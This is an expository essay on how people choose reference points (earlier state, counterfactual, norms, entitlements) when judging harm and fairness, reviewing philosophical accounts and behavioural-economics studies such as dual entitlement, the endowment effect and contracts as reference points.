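# Entitlements and norms as reference points in human judgments of harm

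## Harm as a loss from a reference point

Saying that an event harmed someone usually means that it left the person worse off than some reference point. Psychologists, economists, lawyers and philosophers have all asked what that reference point is. People sometimes compare an outcome with the person's situation just before the event, but they often compare it with what the person was owed or what normally happens. They can therefore judge that one event injured someone and that an outwardly identical event did little or no harm.

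If Ben leaves Ann's yard with a bicycle, he may have stolen it, bought it from her, borrowed it, or taken back his own bicycle after lending it to her. The bicycle moves in the same way in each case, yet most people would say that Ben harmed Ann if he stole it, and would find it odd to say so in the other cases. The cases differ in who owns the bicycle and what Ann and Ben agreed. Ownership is an institutional fact, meaning that it holds because people collectively recognise it, and it cannot be discovered by inspecting the bicycle.

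In *Harm*, the philosopher Andrew Jason Cohen (2018) draws the same contrast with money. Nancy harms Bill by taking the cash from his wallet. When Jill takes the cash from Frank's wallet to collect his debt, as he agreed she could, she does not harm him, even though he might rather have kept the money.

### Setbacks and wrongs

Part of the difficulty is that "harm" has two senses, which the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg separated in *Harm to Others* (1984). In the first, to harm a person is to thwart, set back or defeat an interest of his, meaning anything in which he has a stake. In the second, it is to wrong him, or treat him unjustly. An earthquake does enormous harm in the ordinary sense, as Feinberg remarked in a separate essay, but it invades nobody's interests in the way that usually concerns the law. When Ben takes back his own bicycle, he sets back Ann's interest in getting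 to work but does not wrong her. To decide what the criminal law may forbid, Feinberg counted as harms only those setbacks that are also wrongs.

Later writers have not settled on one usage. Cohen reserves "harm" for a setback that is also a wrong, and calls a mere setback a "hurt". The legal philosopher Stephen Perry, in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003), thinks this definition includes too much. On his view, anyone who adversely affects another person's interest has harmed that person, whether or not they were at fault, and fault bears on blame and legal liability. If someone blamelessly set back another person's interest in an accident, Cohen would call the result a hurt and Perry would call it a harm, even if they agreed on every fact.

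People also disagree about whether trespass is harmful in itself. Suppose an intruder walks through Nancy's house and leaves everything as it was. The legal theorists Simester and von Hirsch hold that a bare trespass violates the owner's right but does no harm. Cohen replies that Nancy has an interest in controlling who enters her home, and that the intruder has wrongfully set back that interest. So on Cohen's account, an act can be harmful without causing any lasting physical change, whereas the returned bicycle involves a physical change but no harm.

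Survey respondents do not normally have these distinctions explained to them before they answer. Someone who says that returning the bicycle did not harm Ann may mean that she lost nothing or that nobody wronged her.

### Four baselines

A setback has to be measured from some level. Cohen calls the difficulty of choosing that level the baseline problem. A reference point is the level or state from which an outcome counts as a gain or a loss, and a baseline is the reference point that someone uses in judging or defining harm. If *w* is how well off Ann is after the event and *b* is the baseline, then she has suffered a harm of size *b* − *w* whenever *w* is below *b*, and no harm otherwise.

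(Some philosophers would not start from a comparison at all. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, contrasts comparative accounts with non-comparative ones, on which simply being badly off constitutes harm. The bicycle cases turn on comparison, so the comparative idea is the one to pursue here.)

There are four main candidates for *b*:

- **The earlier state.** Ann suffers a loss if she is worse off than she was before the event.
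- **What would otherwise have happened.** Ann suffers a loss if she is worse off than she would have been without the event. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparison. In the version that Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states formally, an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur.
- **What normally happens.** Ann suffers a loss if she ends up below the level that people in her position usually have or can usually expect.
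- **What is owed.** Ann suffers a loss if she ends up with less than her entitlement, meaning what people take her to be owed by right, rule, agreement or custom, whether or not a court would enforce it.

The table applies each baseline to the four stories, counting only Ann's use of the bicycle and leaving money aside.

| | Earlier state | What would otherwise have happened | What normally happens | What is owed |
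|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben stole it | Loss | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| Ben bought it | Loss | Loss | No loss: buyers take away what they pay for | No loss: Ann sold it and has the price |
| Ben borrowed it | Loss, for the weekend | Loss, if she would have ridden it | No loss: lent things go out and come back | No loss, unless he keeps it |
| Ben took back his own | Loss | Loss | No loss: borrowed things return to their owners | No loss: Ann owed it to him |

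The sale looks like a loss only because the money is left out. With the price included, it no longer looks like a loss on any of the four baselines, since Ann presumably preferred the cash. The bottom row doesn't change, because Ann receives nothing in exchange when Ben collects his own bicycle. She is worse off than she was that morning, and worse off than if he had stayed at home. A person who compares her position with either of those states will find a loss, just as in the theft.

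### Where the baselines disagree

The earlier state and the counterfactual give the same answers in the table only because the stories are simple. Suppose a second thief, Carl, would have taken the bicycle five minutes after Ben did. Ann is still worse off than she was in the morning, but apart from those five minutes, she is no worse off than she would have been without Ben's theft. Perry discusses a real Wisconsin railway case from the 1920s in which two fires joined and burned down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Whoever started one of the fires made the owner worse off than before, but no worse off than he would have been without that fire.

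In a stock hypothetical, a taxi driver crashes through carelessness and breaks his passenger's leg. The passenger misses his flight, and the plane crashes, killing everyone aboard. He is far better off than he would have been without the taxi crash, but Feinberg conceded that the taxi crash still counts as harm in the common-sense view.

Other examples count against using a person's earlier state as the reference point. Feinberg imagined a gang detaining a beauty-pageant contestant, who then misses a contest that would have won her a million dollars. She has no less than she had the day before, yet she seems to have suffered a large harm, and the counterfactual comparison explains why. Feinberg then added a rival gang that would have seized her if the first had not. In his view, this makes her no worse off than she was before or would have been otherwise, but he still thought it obvious that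 the gang harmed her. In both versions, she received less than others owed her, because they owed her the freedom to compete.

A comparison that looks purely factual can also depend on duties. In another of Feinberg's cases, a doctor treats a patient and improves his condition, but through negligence improves it less than she should have. The patient is better off than before, and may well be better off than if she had never treated him. To find a loss, Feinberg had to ask what would have happened had the doctor acted *as she ought to have done*, which can't be answered without first deciding what she ought to have done. The philosopher Joseph Raz was more explicit about the role of duty. Tahzib quotes him in *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* as saying that a person can harm another by failing in a duty to improve his situation, even if the failure leaves him no worse off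 than he was.

The same person can use different baselines for different purposes. Perry, for example, argues that being harmed means being worse off than before, but that courts should often set compensation by asking what would have happened without the wrongful act.

### What people do and what people ought to do

What normally happens and what is owed agree in every row of the table. This is an accident of the examples, and it hides the distinction social scientists draw between descriptive norms, which are what people in a group usually do, and prescriptive norms, which are what they think one ought to do.

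Suppose Ann lives on a street where thieves take any unlocked bicycle within a day, and she leaves hers unlocked. The theft fits the descriptive norm, since anyone there would expect it, but it violates the prescriptive norm, since her neighbours still think that people ought not to steal. A respondent who shrugs and says "what did she think would happen?" is using the descriptive norm, while one who is indignant on her behalf is using the prescriptive norm. The two norms can also differ over small things, as when everyone agrees that borrowers should return a bicycle on Sunday but most return it on Wednesday.

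An entitlement is narrower than a prescriptive norm. The neighbours may think Ben ought to pump up the tyres before returning the bicycle, without thinking Ann is *owed* pumped tyres.

The choice of baseline can determine whether failing to rescue someone counts as harming them. In one example, Sue is drowning, and a man in a boat could easily save her but turns away. If the baseline is a person's normal condition, here standing on dry land, his refusal keeps her below it and so harms her. Feinberg took a view of this kind. In *Taming the Beast*, a 1985 review of Feinberg's book, Henberg explains the reasoning by comparing a rescue with an unexpected gift of $100. The gift is a pure benefit because it lifts someone who is already at or near the baseline, whereas a rescue only restores a person to the baseline, so withholding it is a harm. Cohen's baseline is instead Sue's condition when the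 boatman finds her. Her interests were already set back, so he does not set them back by leaving, although Cohen agrees that leaving her would be wrong.

Using what a person is owed as the baseline has its own weakness. If property exists only through legal rules, it is circular to call every breach of those rules a harm and then justify the rules by the harm they prevent. In *The Harms and Wrongs of Stealing*, Steel (2008) attributes this worry to the legal theorists Simester and Sullivan, who try to escape the circle by arguing that a working system of property benefits everyone. The circularity is a real problem for justifying the criminal law but less of a problem for studying how people judge harm, because people can use a standard they could not defend from first principles. A researcher still needs a way to find out what respondents think Ann was owed other than asking them whether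 she was harmed.

### Why losses make the choice matter

People seem to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, a tendency called loss aversion. If they weighed the two equally, moving the baseline would often matter little, because it would shift the scores of two outcomes by the same amount and leave their order unchanged.

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, describe a demonstration with 77 students at Simon Fraser University. The experimenters gave some of them a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it. They asked a second group at what prices they would buy one. A third group, the choosers, picked between receiving a mug and receiving the money at each price. The median seller wanted $7.12, the median buyer would pay $2.87, and the median chooser switched from the mug to the money at $3.12. Sellers and choosers faced the same decision, since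 either could go home with a mug or with cash, but only the sellers had to give up something they already had to get the cash.

From the evidence available in 1991, Kahneman and colleagues estimated that losses of small and moderate sums of money weigh about twice as much as equal gains. They expected loss aversion mainly in owners who had bought something to use, because a shop does not suffer a loss when it sells its stock in the ordinary way. Giving up a bicycle should therefore feel worse to someone who rides it than to a dealer. The researchers also argued that the reference point depends on entitlements and expectations as well as the current state of affairs.

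An onlooker might use the two-to-one ratio to decide whether Ben may take back the bicycle he lent to Ann. The bicycle is worth $100 to each of them.

- **Measured from the earlier state**, in which Ann has the bicycle, returning it costs her $100, which counts double, and gives Ben $100. The total is −200 + 100 = −100. Leaving the bicycle where it is scores zero, so the onlooker sides with Ann.
- **Measured from what is owed**, the starting point is Ben with his bicycle. Returning it scores zero. If Ann keeps it, she gains $100 and Ben loses $100, which counts double, for a total of −100. The onlooker sides with Ben.

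The two calculations use the same people, bicycle and dollar values, and differ only in the baseline. The baseline determines whose $100 counts as a loss and so gets the heavier weight, which reverses the verdict. With equal weights, both options would have scored zero on either baseline. The sums are only an illustration, since a ratio estimated from people's choices about their own money may not apply to their judgments about other people's losses. But any judge, regulator or designer of an artificial agent who weights losses more heavily than gains will also reach verdicts that depend on the baseline.

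Survey evidence suggests that ordinary judgments of fairness depend on the reference point in a similar way. Kahneman and colleagues asked residents of Toronto and Vancouver, by telephone, about a car dealer with a two-month waiting list. In one version, the dealer had been selling at list price and now charged $200 more. In the other, he had been selling at $200 below list price and now charged the list price. Of the 130 people who heard the first version, 71 percent called the change unfair, compared with 42 percent of the 123 who heard the second. Customers in both versions pay $200 more than earlier customers did, so comparison with the dealer's previous price cannot explain the difference in responses. At least some respondents must have judged the new price against the list price and treated the old discount as a favour that the dealer was free to stop.

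## How a customary price or wage becomes something owed

The question about the car dealer comes from a larger study by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*. Between May 1984 and July 1985, interviewers telephoned randomly selected adults in Toronto and Vancouver and read them short descriptions of a shop, landlord or employer changing a price, rent or wage. Each interview took about ten minutes and included at most five questions about fairness. To compare two versions of a case, the researchers gave each version to different people, so nobody could adjust a second answer to fit the first.

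Respondents rated each action as completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. The published figures combine the first two ratings as "acceptable" and the last two as "unfair".

In the best-known vignette, a hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of 107 respondents, 82 percent called this unfair. Most respondents seem to have thought that the store owed its customers the old price, even though nobody had promised it to them and, in standard economics, a price rise is an ordinary response to a shortage.

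### The reference transaction and dual entitlement

Kahneman and colleagues explain the answers with a reference transaction, the earlier or customary terms against which people judge a new price, rent or wage. It consists of a reference price, rent or wage, and the positive profit the firm makes on those terms. If the two sides have dealt with each other before, their most recent terms are the reference, unless those terms were explicitly temporary. If they have not, the reference is the going market rate.

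On this account, the reference transaction matters "because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just". The researchers considered only cases in which nobody disputes the old terms, and they added that terms people resent at first can gain the same standing over time. So a descriptive norm (what a store usually charges) determines an entitlement (what the store owes its customers).

Under the rule the researchers call dual entitlement, customers, tenants and workers are entitled to the reference terms, and the firm is also entitled to its reference profit. The firm may not raise its profit by denying them those terms. But if something threatens its reference profit, it may set new terms to protect that profit, even at their expense.

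For a single item, let *p*₀ and *c*₀ be the price and the firm's cost in the reference transaction, and let *p* and *c* be the price and cost now. Then:

- the customer's loss is *p* − *p*₀;
- the firm's gain over its reference profit is (*p* − *c*) − (*p*₀ − *c*₀), which equals (*p* − *p*₀) − (*c* − *c*₀).

The rule is that people judge a price rise unfair when both quantities are above zero. In words, the customer ends up below the reference terms while the firm ends up above its reference profit. For wages, the worker's loss is the old wage minus the new one, and the rest carries over. (This version ignores changes in how many items the firm sells.)

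The table works through the shovel case with different changes in the store's wholesale cost.

| Price | Wholesale cost | Customer's loss | Store's gain | Judgment under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises $5 | Unchanged | $5 | $5 | Unfair |
| Rises $5 | Rises $5 | $5 | $0 | Acceptable |
| Rises $5 | Rises $2 | $5 | $3 | Unfair |
| Unchanged | Falls $5 | $0 | $5 | Acceptable |

In each of the first three rows, a customer pays $5 more than she would have the day before, and $5 more than she would have if the store had not raised its price. Comparing her situation with either the earlier state or the counterfactual gives the same loss in every row, so neither comparison can explain why a higher wholesale cost should excuse the store.

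Kahneman and colleagues worked out the case of the $5 wholesale increase from their definitions. They asked respondents a parallel question about lettuce. After a transport mix-up causes a local shortage, a grocer pays 30 cents more than usual per head and raises the retail price by 30 cents. Of 101 respondents, 79 percent found this acceptable.

The respondents rated fairness and were not asked whether the customer had been harmed. They could think, without contradiction, that the lettuce buyer was 30 cents worse off and that the grocer had not wronged her.

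### Who is entitled to the old terms

The researchers also compared pairs of cases in which the sums of money are the same, or nearly the same, but the entitlements differ.

| Version that most people called unfair | Unfair | Contrasting version | Unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop cuts a current employee's wage from $9 to $7 an hour | 83% | The employee leaves, and the shop pays a replacement $7 | 27% |
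| A company cuts wages by 10 percent | 61% | A company stops paying its usual 10 percent bonus | 20% |
| A company cuts pay by 7 percent, with no inflation | 62% | A company raises pay by 5 percent, with 12 percent inflation | 22% |
| A company that is making money cuts wages by 5 percent | 77% | A company that is losing money cuts wages by 5 percent | 32% |

The $9 employee works in a small photocopying shop that is doing satisfactory business. A nearby factory has closed, and other small shops are now hiring reliable people for similar work at $7. Whether the shop cuts the employee's wage or hires a replacement, it ends up paying $7 for a job that used to pay $9. The current employee's history with the shop makes $9 his reference wage, but a replacement has no such history, so the natural comparison is the going rate of $7.

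A worker's entitlement to a wage can also lapse when the same employer moves them to a different kind of work. In another vignette, a house painter who pays two assistants $9 an hour gives up painting, starts a landscaping business, where the going wage is lower, and pays the same assistants $7. Only 37 percent of respondents called this unfair. Most apparently saw landscaping as a new transaction with its own going rate.

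Many respondents made a similar distinction for housing, judging that a rent increase could be fair for a new tenant but unfair for one renewing a lease. However, few thought it unfair for a landlord to sell the building to someone who intended to raise the existing tenants' rents.

The bonus question works like the car dealer's discount. In both versions, workers whose total incomes have been about average for the community lose about a tenth of their pay. Wages are part of the reference terms, but people can see a bonus as a gain on top of them.

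In the inflation question, workers in both versions lose roughly the same purchasing power. Most respondents seem to have compared the new salary with the old one in dollars, which economists call money illusion. A reference wage can therefore be a dollar amount, even when what that amount buys has changed. Fehr, Goette and Zehnder qualify this in *The Behavioral Economics of the Labor Market*. Citing work by Goette and Huffman, they report that people do take inflation into account while dollar wages are rising, but judge a cut in dollar wages as distinctly more unfair.

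### What a firm may protect

Unemployment was severe in both versions of the question about a 5 percent wage cut, and the company could easily have found good workers for less. The versions differed only in whether the company was making or losing money. A company that is losing money has fallen below its reference profit, so under dual entitlement it may cut wages to restore that profit.

The researchers found the same pattern when they let people answer in their own words. They described a gardener who pays two workers $7 an hour and learns that equally competent people would do the work for $6. When the interviewer said the gardener's business was doing poorly, 67 percent of respondents mentioned replacing the workers or bargaining for a lower wage as fair, compared with 25 percent when the business was doing well.

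Respondents allowed a firm to pass a whole loss on to its customers. In one vignette, a landlord's costs have risen substantially, so the landlord raises the rent to cover them when the lease comes up for renewal. The tenant lives on a fixed income and will have to move, but 75 percent of 151 respondents found the increase acceptable. Kahneman and colleagues point out that such answers do not follow norms of charity. The answers also suggest that respondents were not simply favoring their own interests, since a random sample of adults contains many more tenants than landlords.

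The loss has to be connected to the transaction in question. Respondents considered it unfair for a landlord to raise the rent to make up for income lost elsewhere. But if one of two otherwise identical buildings had needed a more expensive foundation, 62 percent accepted higher rents in that building.

In another vignette, a grocer has several months' supply of peanut butter in stock. He hears that the wholesale price has gone up and immediately raises the price of the jars he already has. Of 147 respondents, 79 percent called this unfair. They seem to have compared the price of each jar with what the grocer had paid for it, which had not changed. An economist might defend the increase because each jar he sells will now cost more to replace.

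### When costs fall

Most of these answers would also fit a simpler cost-plus rule, under which a fair price is the firm's cost plus a customary profit. But when costs fall, a cost-plus rule requires the firm to lower its price, while dual entitlement lets it keep the saving because customers still get the reference price and have lost nothing.

Kahneman and colleagues tested this with a small factory that sells tables for $200. When the cost of making each table fell by $20 and the factory kept its price the same, 47 percent of 100 respondents called it unfair. When the cost fell by $40 and the factory cut the price by $20, only 21 percent of 102 respondents called it unfair. In an earlier survey, the team described a monopolist whose costs fell by $20 on a $150 table. About half of respondents thought the monopolist could keep the entire saving, and fewer than a third would have required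 it to cut the price by the full $20.

So most people reject a strict cost-plus rule. But a 53–47 split is weak support for the idea that a firm is free to keep its savings, especially compared with the large majorities in the shovel and lettuce cases. The researchers concluded only that fairness places no "unequivocal duty" on the firm to share its gains.

Later studies found more support for sharing. Eyster, Madarász and Michaillat (2019) review several of them in *Pricing under Fairness Concerns* to defend a rival theory that customers find a price unfair when it is marked up steeply over cost. In one study, Kalapurakal, Dickson and Urbany asked 189 American business students about a rug that a department store buys for $100 and sells for $200. The cost rises to $120 and the price to $220, and then the cost drops back to $100. On a scale from −3 (extremely unfair) to +3 (extremely fair),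 the students rated keeping the price at $220 as −0.4 and returning it to $200 as +2.3.

This result may be consistent with dual entitlement, because the students had just read that the normal price was $200. If they took that as the reference price, a store that kept charging $220 would be charging customers $20 more than the reference price and making $20 more than its reference profit, which is also unfair under dual entitlement. Konow's survey, described in the same review, is harder to reconcile with the theory. In it, a factory that has been selling a table for $150 finds a supplier who charges $20 less for materials. Dual entitlement would let the factory keep charging $150, and a cost-plus rule would lower the price to $130. American respondents put the new fair price at $138, which gives customers $12 of the $20 saving.

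The asymmetry in the 1986 answers seems real but incomplete, because people are much surer that a firm may pass on a cost increase than that it may keep a saving.

### Shortages, monopolies and captive tenants

Most respondents objected to raising prices in a shortage even when it involved no hardship, though the objection was more common when it did. Kahneman and colleagues tested a shortage without the hardship of the snowstorm in the shovel case. A grocer receives the only shipment of Red Delicious apples in a community where other varieties are plentiful. He pays the usual wholesale cost and charges 25 percent more than usual. Of 102 respondents, 63 percent called this unfair, a smaller majority than for the shovels. Maxwell later compared the two kinds of shortage directly with 72 students at a Florida university, as Eyster and colleagues report. When hardship had driven up demand, 86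 percent thought the price increase unfair, compared with 69 percent when demand had risen in the ordinary way.

The most lopsided published result concerns a tenant who cannot easily leave. A landlord is about to renew the lease on a small house when he learns that his tenant now works nearby and will probably want to stay. He raises the rent by $40 a month more than he had planned, and 91 percent of 157 respondents called this unfair. Dual entitlement correctly predicts that most people will object, but it predicts the same for the apples, where only 63 percent did. The researchers suggest that people find it exceptionally offensive to exploit the special dependence of a particular individual. The rule's two conditions do not include dependence, so at best they predict which side the majority will take, not how large or angry it will be.

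Another vignette describes a grocery chain that faces no competition in one community and charges prices there that average 5 percent higher than elsewhere, although its costs and sales volume are the same. Of 101 respondents, 76 percent called this unfair. Other respondents heard versions in which the prices were 10 or 15 percent higher, and their answers did not differ significantly. If people judged the customer's injury by its distance below a baseline, tripling the mark-up should have made the chain's conduct look worse. They may instead have asked whether the chain had taken something it was not entitled to, which is a yes-or-no question. But each person heard only one mark-up and had nothing to compare it with, which could have hidden some sensitivity to size.

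The researchers used auctions to change the firm's gain without changing the customer's position. A store that has been sold out of Cabbage Patch dolls for a month finds one in a storeroom a week before Christmas and announces that it will sell the doll to the highest bidder. Of 101 respondents, 74 percent called this unfair. When the interviewer added that the proceeds would go to UNICEF, the figure fell to 21 percent. In both versions, the winning customer pays the same amount and the other customers get no doll. But when UNICEF receives the money, the store gains nothing, so the second condition for unfairness is not met.

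People don't object to every auction. The researchers note that nobody accuses a homeowner or the seller of a painting of gouging for taking the highest offer. Their explanation is that a buyer who could resell the house at the same price has not really suffered a loss. The seller's identity may also matter. In one study reported in *Domain Specificity Of Fairness Judgments In Economic Transactions* (1997), the original results held for firms, but people judged parallel actions by individuals to be fair. A second study traced the difference to the greater wealth, power and size that people presume firms to have. If that is right, dual entitlement describes what people expect of firms, and would be a poor guide to how they judge an individual seller, such as a neighbour with a spare shovel.

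### How much the wording matters

The 82 percent who objected to the shovel price were choosing among answers that set "unfair" against "acceptable", so someone who thought the price unfair but tolerable had no way to say so. In *Fairness*, Franciosi, Kujal and colleagues (1995) took the word "fair" out of the question and asked 37 undergraduates to choose among degrees of acceptability or "no opinion". Only 32 percent called the price rise unacceptable. A second group of 41 students was also told that another store had raised its price to $20, and that this store was following in order not to run out of shovels for its regular customers. About 20 percent of that group called the rise unacceptable.

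The samples are tiny, and the two percentages represent twelve and eight students, so the apparent effect of the explanation could easily be chance. The gap between 32 and 82 percent is too large to dismiss as chance, but the rewording, the extra answer option and the use of students could each have contributed to it. It would be rash to read the Canadian figure as the share of people who think the store should not be allowed to raise its price.

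A competitor's price may also have changed the reference transaction itself. Kahneman and colleagues had already observed that when competitors change their prices first, people can compare a firm's new price with either its old price or its competitors' prices. They expected most disagreements about fairness to arise where two such references are available, which would mean that people can agree on the rule and still disagree about how to apply it.

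### From telephone answers to markets

Survey respondents give up nothing by disapproving of a hardware store. The original study partly addressed this objection by asking people what they would do. If the nearer of two drugstores raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily closed, 68 percent said they would switch to the one five minutes further away. This question was still hypothetical, so it did not measure what people actually do.

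In laboratory games the researchers ran with real money, one player proposed how to divide $10, and the other could refuse, in which case neither got anything. Most of the second players were willing to give up $2 rather than accept an unfair division. This shows that unfairness matters to people when money is at stake, but it does not test dual entitlement, because the players had no customary terms to appeal to and probably compared the offer with an equal split.

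Wages provide a closer test. If employers respect the distinction between the photocopying employee and his replacement, pay for new recruits should rise and fall with the labour market, while pay for existing staff should stay much steadier. In their review of the evidence, Fehr and colleagues report that the wages of new hires follow the business cycle closely, while those of current workers hardly respond to it, and that firms often freeze wages rather than cut them. This pattern does not by itself prove that fairness is the cause, but it is what we would expect from the survey answers.

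The people who set prices and wages may not share the public's view of what is fair. Gorman and Kehr (1992) addressed this question for executives in a comment also titled *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*. Even if executives' views differ from the public's, they might still act on the public's, since an employer who thinks a wage cut is fair has reason to avoid it if his workers would resent it. *A Shred of Evidence on Theories of Wage Stickiness* (1989), a small interview survey of people who set wages, offers some support. Its strongest finding was that managers believe perceptions of fairness play a major part in motivating workers. It also found that wage cuts had been surprisingly common despite a booming economy, and that managers' idea of a fair wage policy was much more complicated than never cutting pay. Some of the cuts were at firms that were losing money, which dual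 entitlement allows.

The most serious challenge comes from laboratory markets, where the effect appears and then goes away. Franciosi and colleagues had 144 people trade for real earnings in twelve sessions, each with six buyers and six sellers. In every period, the sellers posted prices and the buyers decided whether to buy. Halfway through, the experimenters replaced a tax on the sellers' profits with a sales tax. This raised the sellers' costs by a quarter, but it also shifted the competitive price so that sellers would get a larger share of the gains from trade.

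Everyone learned about the sellers' costs in some sessions, the sellers' share of the profits in others, and neither in the rest. If dual entitlement governed the market, prices should have risen quickly when buyers could see that costs had gone up, and slowly when buyers could see that sellers would profit from the change.

This happened at first. Average prices jumped immediately to the new competitive level when costs were displayed, but stayed where they had been before the tax change when profits were displayed. By the tenth period the difference had disappeared, and prices in all sessions were close to the competitive level of $2.90. An earlier experiment by Kachelmeier, Limberg and Schadewald, in which buyers posted the prices, had similar results.

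Sellers must have held prices down from the start, since buyers rarely refused a profitable purchase. In the sessions that disclosed profits, buyers turned down 23 such purchases after the tax change, but 22 of those refusals came from a single session, whose prices were not unusually high. The sellers either thought a rise would be unfair or feared that buyers would refuse to pay it.

Franciosi and colleagues conclude that fairness in their experiment reflected what people expected, not a lasting preference they would keep giving up money to satisfy. Sellers who cared about fairness for its own sake would have kept accepting lower profits, and these sellers did not. Korth and Napel (2009) also describe fairness effects in market experiments as mainly temporary, and add that many studies have found no significant effect.

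The fading limits what a telephone survey can show about long-run prices. It is less of a problem for the claim that people judge a new price against customary terms. The experiment recorded what people charged and paid, and a buyer may pay a price that she still thinks unfair. Kahneman and colleagues also would not have predicted that the old price would remain the reference forever, since on their account any terms that last long enough can become the reference. The ten periods may have been long enough for buyers and sellers to stop thinking of the old price as normal.

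## How reference points form, and when they shift

If ten rounds of trading can make people stop treating an old price as normal, people must learn their reference points and can unlearn them. Ann might feel entitled to a bicycle because she has it, because she is used to having one, because she expected to keep it, because Ben agreed she could have it, or because she worked for it. Researchers have tried to isolate each of these sources in the laboratory, mostly with students and small sums of money.

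### Possession

Students who had just received a mug by chance asked more than twice as much to sell it as others would pay for one. People tend to value a thing more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect.

The mug result comes from a series of experiments that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) reported in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*. They designed the experiments partly to rule out other explanations, such as sellers asking for too much out of habit or students misunderstanding the trading rules. So 44 Cornell students first traded tokens, each marked with the amount of cash the experimenter would pay for it. The students had no reason to grow attached to the tokens, and they traded almost exactly as many as economic theory predicts.

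The researchers then gave a mug to every other student and ran the market again under the same rules. Chance decided who got the 22 mugs, so about half should have gone to students who valued them less than a potential buyer did, which implies 11 trades in each round. The students made only a fifth as many, and they did not trade more as they gained experience over four rounds. Across four such experiments, people traded tokens at 91 percent of the expected volume, but mugs, pens and binoculars at only 31 percent.

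Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler suspected that confusion about the procedure could still explain the gap. In 2005, they trained people extensively in how the experiment would set the price before asking what they would pay or accept for a mug, and found no significant gap. In *The Willingness to Pay* (2011), they concluded that experimenters can make the gap for such goods appear or disappear by changing the procedure.

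Attempts to repeat their experiment have given mixed results. In *The Willingness to Pay—Willingness to Accept Gap*, Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) used the same procedures and again found no gap for mugs, but they found a persistent gap for lotteries. In *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) did find a gap for mugs, even among people who had made no obvious mistakes in the practice rounds.

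People often ask a higher price for things they already hold, but it is less certain that possession alone is the reason. The mug experiments also measure how much an owner wants to keep something, which is different from what onlookers think she is owed. A thief may grow fond of Ann's bicycle too, but few people would see that as a reason not to return it.

### Experience

Herz and Taubinsky (2018), in *What Makes a Price Fair?*, tested whether people who are used to good terms come to insist on them. Their main experiment had 150 participants, mostly students in Zurich, and two phases of fifteen rounds each.

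In the first phase, proposers offered responders a share of 100 chips, which the experimenters later converted into money. Offers averaged 78 chips in markets where two proposers competed for one responder, and 31 in markets where two responders competed for one proposer. The experimenters assigned people to the markets at random, so the responders who received generous offers had done nothing to deserve them.

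In the second phase, one proposer faced one responder. Before seeing the offer, the responder named the smallest number of chips he would accept, and if the offer was lower, neither player got anything. Both groups of responders played the same game, but in the first round the average minimum was 36 chips for those from the low-offer market and 49 chips, or 36 percent more, for those from the high-offer market.

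(Both groups would accept much less than half of the money. Each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so an equal split would have given the responder 75 chips.)

Herz and Taubinsky describe the responders with a model that resembles the *b* − *w* formula for harm. Let Π be the total money paid to both players, *π* the responder's part of it, and *r* the share he feels entitled to. His baseline is then *r*Π. If he gets less than this, his utility is

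*π* − *β*(*r*Π − *π*),

where *β* measures how much he minds falling short. He refuses any offer that would leave this figure below zero, which is what he gets by refusing.

If both groups were equally bothered by getting less than they felt entitled to, their answers imply that the low-offer group felt entitled to about 40 percent of the money and the high-offer group to about 60 percent. But the answers are also consistent with both groups feeling entitled to half and the high-offer group being about twice as bothered by getting less (*β* is 0.94 for them and 0.46 for the low-offer group). The experiment therefore doesn't show whether experience moved people's reference point or changed how much they minded falling short of it.

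The effect faded as the two groups went on playing the same game, though the paper is inconsistent about how much. According to its introduction, the gap shrank by about half over fifteen rounds, but according to its results section, it declined slightly, from 13 chips to about 10. The estimated trend, a loss of 0.44 chips per round, would remove about 6 of the 13 chips, which is closer to half. The average gap over all fifteen rounds was about 10 chips. Either way, a good part of the gap remained after the conditions that produced it had ended.

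People also learned from the terms others received. In a second experiment, proposers became responders in the second phase. A proposer in the low-offer market had seen low offers but had profited from them, so the researchers could separate the effect of seeing offers from the effect of earnings. In a third experiment, everyone learned the average offer in both markets. Across all three experiments, with 444 participants, Herz and Taubinsky attribute between half and three-quarters of the effect to the offers people had seen, and the rest to their own earnings. The influence of the offers they had seen was no longer statistically significant after the eighth round, while the influence of their own earnings stayed fairly steady.

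### Expectation

People can also judge an outcome against one that has never happened. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, propose that the reference point is what a person recently expected to get. In an early draft, quoted in Decision Science News' *Modeling Preferences That Respect Reference Points*, they conclude that someone who expects her circumstances to improve will feel a loss if they stay the same. A worker who was counting on a 5 percent raise and gets 2 percent may be disappointed, even though her pay went up.

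Kőszegi and Rabin require these expectations to be rational, which includes being right about one's own behavior. Someone who knows that she would sell her mug at the going price cannot also expect to take it home. In the mug experiments, students who receive a mug to keep probably expect to keep it, so they may treat selling it as a loss partly because it disappoints that expectation, and not only because they give up the mug. Shops expect to sell their goods, which would explain why they do not treat ordinary sales as losses.

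Expectations explain less well what people think others owe them. Herz and Taubinsky rule out rational expectations as the explanation for their results. Ann's neighbors can fully expect an unlocked bicycle to be stolen and still think the thief is obliged to return it.

### Agreement

A contract gives people something definite to expect, and Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, argue that it also determines what each side feels entitled to. One of their examples is a caterer hired for a wedding. A judge can establish whether she provided food, but not whether the cake was any good. If she feels badly treated, she can keep to the letter of the contract while skimping on the ingredients or refusing to discuss last-minute worries. Hart and Moore call this shading. They assume that doing the job well is no more of a burden to her than doing it grudgingly, so her choice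 depends on whether she thinks she got what she was owed.

In their theory, each party feels entitled to the best outcome for itself that the contract allows, and no more. A party's grievance, *a*, is the gap between that outcome and the one it gets. The party then shades its performance until it has reduced the other side's payoff by *θa*, where *θ* is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how willing and able people are to retaliate.

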